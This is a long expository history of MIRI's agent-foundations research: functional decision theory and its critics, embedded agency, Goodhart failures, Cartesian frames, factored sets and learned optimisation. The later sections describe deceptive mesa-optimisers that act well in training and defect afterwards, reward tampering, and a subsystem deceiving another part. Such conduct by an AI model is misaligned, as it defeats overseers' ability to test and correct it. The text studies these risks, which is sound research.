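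Alice loses nothing if she shows a low card. But Bob knows how she reasons, so if she shows every low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1. She therefore loses an average of 50 cents a game with this policy. If she never shows her card, Bob always gives a probability of one half that it is high, and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden, because she would have wanted to commit to that before the draw.

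Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a version of FDT in which the agent likewise chooses a whole policy. They used the simpler rule for single actions in the paper because they thought the difference mattered only with several agents. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later brought FDT into the academic literature through the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### What if the function had answered differently?

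The FDT formula needs the diagram G, and nobody knows a general method for drawing it. The diagram would have to supply the logical counterfactuals that MIRI already lacked in 2014. For example, it would have to show what else would change if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, which is an odd question.

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote their rule using an operation that adjusts an agent's beliefs as if a false mathematical sentence were true. They could not define that operation, so they instead required a diagram of what depends on what as an input. An agent using causal decision theory also needs a diagram, but Pearl had explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for mathematical structure, and called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

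They found it somewhat encouraging that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But that case is easier because the mathematician doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly the agent's reasoning can then fail.

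A program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as it can. In its proofs, it can use its own code and the fact that it will get whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

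The trouble arises because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If S has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program's proof system can prove this by the same steps. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S itself, so the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

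Further reasoning will not help, because S is true of this program. In the ordinary sense of "would", the program would have received $10 if it had taken the $10, but its logic cannot express that sense.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either, because conditional probabilities break down for an action the agent is certain not to take, as they do in a logical inductor. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain, on the grounds that a cosmic ray could always hit its circuits, may not help. An agent that always turns left might conclude that it would turn right only if its circuits were damaged, and keep turning left to avoid the damage.

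Another proposal is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the real results. This works in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant describe one where it fails. An applicant for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read his source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would treat it as a fluke. If the applicant learned from this that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it, he would not get the job. The proposal fails here because an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action when others expect it.

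### Why MIRI studied the problem

People easily choose the $10, and so would any marketable AI system. Demski and Garrabrant's aim was deconfusion, as Soares had said of FDT in 2018. They wanted to know what sensible decision-makers do that these formal agents fail to do, in a case where the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. They were not predicting that advanced machines would fall for spurious proofs. They compared themselves to a computer scientist who studies a model too slow to run because it may help explain programs that people do run.

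Yudkowsky and Soares had also given a more practical reason in 2017. Programs are easier to copy and predict than people, so AI systems will often meet their own copies, or programmers who act on forecasts of the systems' behaviour. They concluded that somebody would need to formalise practical alternatives to CDT and EDT. FDT is not yet such an alternative, because using its formula requires a diagram that nobody knows how to construct. The work did make this gap much easier to see, since older theories assumed that an agent can ask what would happen if it acted otherwise.

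Some readers inferred from the theory that if FDT agents cooperate with one another, a powerful AI might cooperate with people too. Soares (2022), writing as So8res in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, called this a common confusion. One of his examples was the suggestion that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons.

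The formula doesn't support that hope. An FDT agent cooperates with its twin because the same output determines both moves, and the agent gets a better outcome when both cooperate. It gives no weight to the twin's welfare unless it already cares about it. People don't run the AI's decision function, and if they can't predict the AI accurately, they can't make their help depend on how it would later treat them. An AI that uses FDT would then have no reason to spare them anything.

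### The philosophers' objections

Yudkowsky and Soares first sent their paper to a philosophy journal. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz then explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Schwarz asks you to imagine an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. You can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz considers this insane because you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid receiving it. He admits that this is a clash of judgements that neither side can settle from neutral premises.

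Yudkowsky and Soares thought they could support FDT with something better than judgements, because FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz replied that this depends on whom one compares. Those who pay do better among people who have already received a threat, but those who would refuse do better among people in general, because they receive fewer threats. He accepted that the wider comparison would matter to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the engineer could also build an agent that follows causal decision theory and is vengeful and too proud to pay, or one that follows it and cares about its twin.

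He also described a case in which FDT seems to make people worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the son would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have children. A man with the same father who followed causal decision theory would also exist, and would have a better life.

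A reader replied that if every generation is certain to choose alike, the story is inconsistent, because the first ancestor would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he had meant the father was only likely to make the same choice as his son, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. His example is a serious problem for the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares had limited that claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, but they had no formal definition of fairness.

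The dispute over fairness continued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), where the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader pointed out that one can invent such a government for any theory, which is why supporters of FDT exclude these cases. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* more usefully cautions that an agent maximising expected utility by the standards of a theory like FDT will not necessarily gain more resources than its rivals.

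CDT has awkward cases too. In one, Death has predicted which of two cities an agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Fleeing to the other city costs $1,000. An agent using CDT treats Death's location as fixed when it considers moving, so it wants to flee whenever it expects to stay, and to stay whenever it expects to flee. Suppose the agent values survival at $1,000,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give it a 50 per cent chance of surviving. It declines because, by CDT's calculation, it already has at least a 50 per cent chance without the coin, even though it also believes that Death will find it wherever it goes.

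Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that this mismatch could be used to drain a causal agent of money, but they did not show how. Demski pursued the same line of attack in *Dutch-Booking CDT: Revised Argument* (2020), arguing that causal agents are open to a Dutch book. Schwarz was not persuaded by the cases in the 2017 paper, and knew of no case in which he thought CDT, properly stated, went wrong.

### A bomb in the box

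The philosopher William MacAskill gave the best-known counterexample in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb there only because she expected you to choose the right-hand box. She left a note explaining this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will react to what you do.

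FDT recommends the left-hand box. If your decision function outputs "left", it almost certainly did so in the simulation, in which case there is no bomb. With these odds, an FDT agent would choose the right-hand box only if it valued its life at more than $100 × 10²⁴. MacAskill thought that any sound theory must satisfy a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option if you know exactly what each one will bring. Here you know that one option is a painful death and the other costs $100.

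Demski, who evidently wrote the longest replies under the post, compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a good bet, at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and lost. People who would choose left save $100 in all but a tiny fraction of cases, and in his view a decision problem includes the odds of getting into it. The comparison is not quite exact, because the gambler can no longer withdraw his bet, while the person facing the bomb can still choose the right-hand box. The two sides disagree about whether the earlier odds should still govern that choice.

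Another commenter asked what the simulated person sees. If the simulation also shows a bomb, someone who sees a bomb cannot tell whether he is real or simulated. If he cares only about himself, he should choose Right, because that saves his life if he is real and he has nothing to lose if he is simulated. An updateless agent cannot reason this way, because its goals concern the whole history of the world and give no special weight to whichever copy is "me". The commenter thought this was a real difficulty for people, who may well be selfish in this sense, but not for an AI, because nobody needs to build an AI to be selfish.

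MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's missing account of logical counterfactuals. In one example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so FDT apparently implies that you should treat her success as a mere correlation and take both boxes. But the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. Demski replied that taking both boxes might be correct against such a crude predictor. He also thought that, under a good theory of logical counterfactuals, a shared upbringing might link your choice to those of other Scots.

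It may also be impossible to say which function a physical object computes. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator gives the negative of each of our answers, but if it means the opposite, the two calculators compute the same function. Both descriptions fit the machine's physical workings, so there may be no fact about whether a predictor computes the same function as you. MacAskill concluded that FDT was less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

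Schwarz had made a related point about proofs by contradiction. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a false mathematical statement. By that standard, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, box B would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars and a round square.

Demski conceded much of this. He said the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. A causal agent that is itself a computer program may also be able to prove what it will do, and must then imagine doing something else. He said that logical induction had so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, which behaves like FDT in some problems but not others.

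MacAskill thought one could keep what is attractive about FDT without adopting it, by using CDT to judge actions and, separately, to judge what kind of person to be. On this view, defecting against your twin may be the right act even if it is better to be someone who cooperates. Demski objected that the best kind of agent should also be one that takes the best actions. A CDT agent that can choose how it will decide in future would give up CDT for many problems, while an FDT agent would keep its own rule. For MIRI, which wanted agents that approve successors like themselves, this was a strong point in FDT's favour. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which available action is best.

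The two sides may therefore be answering different questions, as *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests after describing the debate as an impasse. That would explain why a decade of thought experiments has changed so few minds, but FDT would still lack the theory of logical counterfactuals that it needs however the debate is interpreted.

Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal had started much of this work, eventually shifted most of his attention from decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it. He left a list of unsolved problems, including how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. He also did not know how people should reason about the link between their own choices and another agent's. An idealised program might treat that link as a well-defined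 mathematical question, but people lack a mathematical description of themselves. As far as he knew, nobody had found a definitive solution to any problem on the list, and most were wide open.

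## Embedded agency: a restatement of the whole problem

Functional decision theory needs a diagram of everything that depends on the agent's decision. Such a diagram is usually easy to draw from outside the decision problem, but Demski and Garrabrant suspected that this ease was misleading. Anyone who describes a problem and then asks which agent would do well in it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant considered that division "most of the work", and an agent inside the world has to make it for itself.

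*Embedded Agency*, a survey that began as a series of posts in autumn 2018 and was expanded in 2020, brings nearly all of MIRI's open problems under one question: how can something reason and act well when it is part of the world it is reasoning about? The survey explains why known methods fail and mentions partial answers where they exist, but it doesn't offer a general solution.

### Alexei and Emmy

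Demski and Garrabrant explain the question with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he knows at once how each would respond to any sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can change him. AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei.

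Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She will take only one action, and her choice is another fact about that world, so there is no function she can try different inputs on. Each of her difficulties corresponds to an assumption of standard models and to one of the survey's four subproblems.

| Standard assumption | Emmy's situation | Subproblem | Topics from the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
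| Fixed channels carry observations in and actions out | No clear boundary separates her from everything else | Decision theory | Decision theory |
| The agent can hold every possible world in its head | She is smaller than the world | Embedded world-models | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
| The agent never has to examine or change itself | She can improve herself or build a successor | Robust delegation | Vingean reflection, error tolerance, value specification |
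| The agent is a single indivisible thing | She consists of parts that may conflict | Subsystem alignment | None |

Demski and Garrabrant call their list largely a rearrangement of the 2014 agenda, although subsystem alignment has no counterpart among that agenda's six topics. They also warn that the difficulties overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, making it unclear which actions count as hers.

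### Choosing from the inside

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent that knows its own code can go wrong even when no one else is involved. Predictors add another difficulty, because they can tell Emmy what she will do. Suppose she would buy a car if an accurate predictor announced that she would buy it, and walk away if it announced that she would walk away. The predictor can then control her by choosing which announcement to make. But if she always does the opposite of what she hears, no accurate predictor can tell her what she will choose. Emmy's pattern of responses therefore determines which predictions are possible, and the predictor chooses among those.

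Updateless decision theory handles this by having the agent choose in advance how it will respond to each possible observation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires the earlier self to foresee every situation, whereas a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities. The earlier self is also less capable, yet it has the harder calculation to do. With two actions and ten possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation compares two options, but one that plans in advance has to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of response.

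### Modelling a world that contains the model

Suppose Emmy has to map a road before it is built, and the builders will look at her map and then build the road somewhere else. Any map she draws will be wrong, however much she knows about the builders. Reflective oracles deal with one version of this problem by answering some questions at random, but agents that use them still need unlimited computing power.

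Emmy is smaller than the world she models, which causes trouble even when nobody reacts to her model. If the true world is too big to be among a Bayesian reasoner's hypotheses, the reasoner still has one useful guarantee. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the reasoner gives any series of observations at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The reasoner's total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most log₂(1/w) more than the hypothesis's. For a hypothesis that starts at 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the series.

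This guarantee covers only predictions. If the reasoner's hypotheses don't include the truth, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimates of hidden quantities may be poor, and it may misidentify what causes what. The known theorems about how well AIXI acts all assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.

Emmy also needs both rough models, which contain things like tables and chairs, and more detailed ones, with some way to move between them when they conflict. Standard probability theory helps little with this. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in rough models, and that this is why people can keep their values when physicists revise their account of matter. This is a hint about the 2014 problem of identifying carbon atoms in a new picture of the world, though it doesn't explain what should happen if the rough model itself changes.

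### Trusting a cleverer helper

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable successor or helper to pursue one's own goals. The tiling research concerned whether an agent could trust such a successor. Demski and Garrabrant also consider the successor's position, which they compare to that of someone helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have definite goals, or may want things that make sense only in a mistaken picture of the world. By asking the right questions, the helper can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

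People usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they give the helper a measure that tends to correlate with it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, using a classification Garrabrant had developed with David Manheim.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a less skilled team than the general link between height and skill suggests, because some of the players' extra height doesn't come with extra skill. Knowing how the noise is distributed can help in choosing better. Suppose ability is usually within a point or two of zero, and a faulty test adds or subtracts 10 points at random. A candidate who scores 10.2 has an ability of either 0.2 or 20.2, and one who scores −8 has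 an ability of either 2 or −18. Since 20.2 and −18 are practically impossible, the second candidate is better.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.

Extremal Goodhart appears when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds. Small tests may not reveal this. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is a partial remedy that limits how strongly the system optimises. Suppose designers have a range of ordinary plans whose scores overstate their value by 1 point on average. The quantiliser picks a plan at random from the best-scoring tenth. Even if all the error is in that tenth, the average overstatement there is at most 10 points. Restricting the choice to the top hundredth raises the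 limit to 100. But it is unclear how designers would find a range of plans they could trust, and a quantiliser has no particular reason to build successors that limit their optimisation in the same way.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to appear only under the strongest optimisation, after regressional, causal and extremal Goodhart. A designer who has dealt with the earlier failures may therefore not have seen the worst ones.

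"Embedded Agency" also discusses a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that the machine should instead evaluate each predicted future using its current estimate of what is valuable. It would then have no incentive to tamper with that estimate, because the current estimate would rate such a plan poorly. But a machine that tries to satisfy whatever people want may still give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

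### Parts that work against the whole

An agent that builds houses may need a part that designs stairs. That part should treat stairs only as parts of a house, because otherwise it might fill the house with them. But if it has to account for the whole goal, it becomes a second house-builder, and the agent's problem is no smaller.

The survey also gives the example of an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to check how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, its easiest way to succeed may be to deceive the first. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't very realistic to treat these parts as separate agents with their own goals. They use the example to argue that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

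A designer may be able to avoid such conflicts between deliberately built parts. Avoiding them is harder when the agent searches a huge number of possibilities for a solution, because the search may find something that pursues its own goals. This part of the survey is the closest to present-day machine learning.

### Curiosity as a motive

The 2018 series ended with *Embedded Curiosities*, a short essay on MIRI's motives. MIRI was concerned that the basic concepts of agency stop working when the agent is inside its world, and that future developers who still relied on them would be in a bad position to understand what they were building. As in the rocket story, MIRI denied that each problem corresponded to a specific accident. It did not expect a future system to cause a disaster by being "too Bayesian", or anyone to write such a system in second-order logic.

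Curiosity had practical advantages, according to the essay, though it was not the ultimate reason for the work. It leads researchers to check shaky assumptions that they might otherwise be tempted to rely on to get results quickly. Demski and Garrabrant later likened this work to science and most alignment research to engineering. They hoped to build enough background understanding to make the alignment problem more manageable, so that developers could analyse a system's internal properties and be confident about its future behaviour.

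The essay mostly did not defend its central claim. MIRI wrote that the arguments about whether AI needs particular conceptual insights were long, and that the series had not tried to go through them. It mentioned that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of these concepts. That supports the worry that developers could build something powerful while they are still confused. It also shows that intelligence can be produced without these concepts, so the case for the research has to be that they are necessary for trust.

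### Cartesian frames

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant next proposed treating the boundary between agent and world as one of many ways to describe a situation. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination. The frames are called Cartesian because they separate agent from environment, as Descartes separated mind from matter, but here the separation is part of the description, not the world. In slides for a talk on *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) named game theory, Hutter's agent model and Judea Pearl's work on causality as the idea's sources.

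His main example concerns an agent that can see whether it is raining before it decides whether to carry an umbrella:

| The agent's option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

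One can work out the agent's inputs and outputs from the table, so the frame doesn't list them. An agent controls a fact if it has one option that makes the fact true whatever the environment does, and another that makes it false. This agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. An agent observes a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two of its options, it must have an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false. This agent observes whether it rains. Without the last two rows, it couldn't, because it would have no option that treats rain and sun differently.

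Garrabrant proved that, except in trivial cases, an agent cannot observe anything it controls. If this agent could observe whether it carries an umbrella, it would need an option that leaves the umbrella at home if the agent carries it and takes it if the agent doesn't, which is impossible. The result makes precise why predictions of an agent's own choices cause so much trouble in decision theory.

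The definitions have odd consequences. A bystander with only one option counts as observing everything, because it never has to act differently. And if a meteor might destroy the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, because nothing it does can ensure that it exists. Garrabrant added an operation that restricts a frame to the cases without a meteor, which restores the agent's control.

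Frames also make it possible to compare agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the theory to philosophers with the example of a company. The agent can be the whole company, its sales department, or an assistant in that department, and the agents outside the chosen one become part of the environment. The same mathematics covers commitments. A driver who promises not to use a certain road has fewer options than before, and the theory treats her as a subagent of her earlier self.

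In 2020 MIRI described the theory as an intended successor to the standard model, in which an agent and its environment persist over time and exchange information through fixed channels. MIRI was particularly interested in approximate versions of subagents and of the order of events. More generally, MIRI thought researchers often get stuck because they look at a problem the wrong way or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions.

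Cartesian frames do provide such a formalism, but they assume that the agent can choose freely among its options, and this is the hard thing to explain about a deterministic program. Garrabrant was studying what an agent could do, and left what it should do for later. The theory therefore doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem or give an engineer a way to find the agent in a trained network.

### Finite factored sets

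Garrabrant's 2021 work concerned time and causation. Pearl had shown that one can sometimes infer what causes what from statistics, without an experiment. In the MIRI talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant praised this work highly but argued that it tacitly depends on somebody having already decided which variables to measure. He wanted to start from the set of all possibilities and treat every question about them as a variable.

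A factorisation of a set is a list of questions for which every combination of answers identifies exactly one member. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the questions could be whether the number is less than 2 and whether it is odd. Answering yes to both identifies 1. Garrabrant was surprised that an online encyclopedia of over 300,000 number sequences did not include the number of factorisations for sets of each size.

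The questions in a factorisation are its factors. The history of any other question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, and two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

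These definitions can sometimes reveal the order of two events from data about those two events alone, which Pearl's method cannot do. Suppose a sender transmits a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 otherwise, and noise on the line flips one bit in ten. Someone has a long list of sent and received bits but doesn't know which column is which. The correlation between the columns doesn't help, because correlation is symmetrical. Garrabrant adds a third question, whether the two bits differ. They differ in 10 per cent of cases whether the sent bit is 1 or 0, but in about 21 per cent of cases when the received bit is 1 and about 5 per cent when it is 0. Only the sent bit is independent of whether the bits differ, and this is the evidence that it came first.

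The order follows in three steps:

1. Anyone who knows the received bit and whether the bits differ can work out the sent bit. The sent bit's history therefore lies within the other two histories combined.
2. The sent bit is independent of whether the bits differ, so those two histories share nothing. The sent bit's history must lie entirely within the received bit's.
3. The two bits cannot have the same history. If they did, the history of whether they differ would also lie within it. Since it shares nothing with the sent bit's history, it would have to be empty, but then the answer would never vary. The sent bit therefore comes first.

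The method assumes that independence is never a coincidence. If the sender transmits 1 and 0 equally often, the received bit is also independent of whether the bits differ, and the argument would imply that each bit comes before the other. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 9), Garrabrant acknowledged that his framework, like Pearl's, treats probabilities such as one half as special coincidences. This is awkward because people with no reason to favour either of two answers naturally give each a probability of one half. He suggested adding rules of symmetry, but didn't know whether the main theorem would still hold in the same form.

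The main theorem also fails for infinite sets in general. Garrabrant described his examples of inferring time as proofs of concept and hoped somebody would write a program to search for more.

He found this work about as exciting as logical induction. He was mainly interested in embedded agency. A causal diagram with a single node for an agent can't also include a rougher description of the same agent, because it is unclear which of the two the arrows should connect to. A factored set can include both. He also hoped for "logical causality from logical induction", which might help with the diagram that functional decision theory lacks.

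The Alignment Newsletter suggested that finite factored sets might help describe how a deep learning system gets from raw data to features. Deep learning finds its own features, while existing theories of causal inference need the features to be supplied. The hope is reasonable, but the two-bit example is far simpler than a network with billions of parameters.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Roughly, Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

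Suppose a machine prints an endless series of digits. Every second digit is 0, and the others follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that every second digit is 0 and that the others could be anything. It will bet confidently on the digits it understands, and on the others it will accept only bets that it cannot lose. It can do this without a true description of the whole machine. The drawback is that the agent is pessimistic and prepares for the worst about anything its hypothesis leaves open.

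MIRI was interested because the framework seemed to apply to so many of its problems, including decision theory, self-reference and reasoning when there may be many copies of oneself. Kosoy hoped it would allow these problems to be studied with learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. Of the three frameworks, this one most directly addresses Emmy's inability to hold the true world in her head.

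### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Evan Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant and three others, is the paper most likely to have influenced work with trained systems. Demski and Garrabrant refer readers to it for a detailed account of the problem of search.

Programmers usually find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system themselves. If the task is hard enough and the search powerful enough, the search may find a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, even if the programmers did not intend this. The original search is called the base optimiser, and the system it finds is called a mesa-optimiser, from "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

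A mesa-optimiser can have a different objective from the base optimiser that produced it. The base optimiser keeps whatever scores well in training, and an objective that only correlates with the intended one may score well enough. If the goal is to make pizza, the mesa-optimiser might aim to knead dough. The difference may not matter until the system meets conditions absent from its training. Demski and Garrabrant give evolution as a real example. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things and sometimes deliberately prevent reproduction.

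A mesa-optimiser that understands its situation could behave well during training so that the base optimiser keeps it, and change its behaviour afterwards. Repeatedly simulating the end of training might not catch it, because training usually rewards good average performance and such a system could fail only once, when the failure would do the most damage.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show how little testing alone can establish. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand its code, so they can only run it and watch. Among all programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one waits the longest. To be certain that a program of that length is safe, testers would have to watch for longer than that. But the longest wait grows faster with program length than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical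 test is long enough. The argument covers the worst case among all possible programs, and doesn't establish how common such late-failing programs are among the networks that gradient descent finds, or what researchers could learn by looking inside those networks.

It is hard to credit the embedded agency framing with this idea, because Yudkowsky had already described the problem in 2015, three years before the survey, under the name "optimization daemons". The survey presented it as one of the problems of an agent made of parts. The basic argument needs only a powerful search and a measure of success, and doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, logical induction or a theory of counterfactuals. Garrabrant contributed to both works, but that doesn't show that agent-foundations mathematics produced the argument.

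Researchers later used it in work on machine learning. In 2020 Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. One of his criteria was inner alignment, or whether a trained system's own objective matches the one its training rewarded. MIRI also reported that Mark Xu, whom Hubinger was mentoring, had written about whether gradient descent produces systems that only pretend to share their designers' goals. Builders use gradient descent, so this gives them something to look for, although the argument doesn't include a way to detect it.

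## MIRI's progress grades and the 2017–2020 software programme

Other researchers could check MIRI's published theorems, but it was harder to judge how far each one had advanced the 2014 agenda. For several years MIRI forecast how much progress it would make in each research area and afterwards graded its own work. In 2017 it started a second programme, built around software, and kept most of the results private.

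### Forecasts and grades

MIRI began grading its progress informally in early 2016, when Soares compared its progress in 2015 with what he had expected and made personal predictions for the rest of 2016. MIRI (2016) published both in August and promised public forecasts from 2017. By August MIRI already had a large, unannounced result on logical uncertainty, so its correct forecast for that area in 2016 doesn't show much foresight.

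MIRI graded its progress in each area from 1 to 5: 1 was "limited", 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that a grade depended on the largest result in the area, so ten modest results in a year received the same 3 as one.

Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018 and regrouped the areas under the four headings of the embedded agency survey. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the earlier figures under both sets of headings. MIRI added the 2018 grades in its review of that year. The table lists each forecast before its grade.

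| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside the world (later "embedded world-models") | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2, no separate grade |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2, no separate grade |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1, no separate grade |
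| Robust delegation (mostly the three areas above) | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | None | None | None | 2 → 2 |
| Other | None | None | None | 2 → 2 |

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives the 2016 forecast in the first row as 3, but MIRI's other posts give it as 5, so the 3 is probably a mistake.

From 2015 to 2017, eight of the fifteen forecasts for the original five areas matched the grade exactly. Some others were far off. In 2016 Soares expected little from Vingean reflection and modest progress on error tolerance and value specification, and the opposite happened. MIRI pointed out that the new headings hide this. Under robust delegation the errors cancel, so a forecast of 3 looks close to a grade of 4.

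### What rose and what stalled

MIRI gave 5s only to logical uncertainty. In *2015 in review*, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (2016), wrote that the most important advance of 2015 was probably the division of the problem into a logical part and a statistical part. Logical induction solved the two together in 2016. MIRI also counted reflective oracles towards the 2015 grade.

Logical induction raised the grade for Vingean reflection too. According to *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI had planned to put less work into that area, having seen no major advance there since late 2012. Logical inductors then proved useful for several open tiling problems.

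Soares was delighted. He had once said he would be thrilled by serious progress within five years on any of five big open problems: reasoning well under logical uncertainty, identifying the best available decision, learning from inside an environment, finding what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. A year later, in MIRI's (2016) online question session, he said that logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. Judging by the grades, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter reasoners were two of these.

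MIRI gave its progress in decision theory a 3 every year until 2018. Researchers steadily produced new results but made no progress on the central difficulty, logical counterfactuals. In 2015, for example, they tried to define counterfactuals using the lengths of proofs. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about this and then a revised version, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both were false.

Error tolerance (getting a machine to accept correction) and value specification (getting it to pursue the right goals) never received a grade above 2. These were the parts of the agenda that a builder would need most directly. Bourgon suggested that the 2015 result on corrigibility was poor either because the problem was less tractable than MIRI had thought, or because solving it might first require a better theory of logical uncertainty, so that a machine could model operators who don't know everything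 their own preferences imply. The low grades for value specification in 2015 partly reflect low priority, but in 2016 MIRI meant to concentrate on both areas and still fell short.

In 2016 MIRI had also adopted a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, to work on these two areas. The agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, assumed that very capable AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. It was MIRI's most direct attempt to connect its theory with machine learning, and MIRI planned to give it about half of its research effort. Little more than a year later, in 2017, MIRI cut back this work because the problems looked less tractable than those on its other agendas and the researchers who had worked on them left for other projects.

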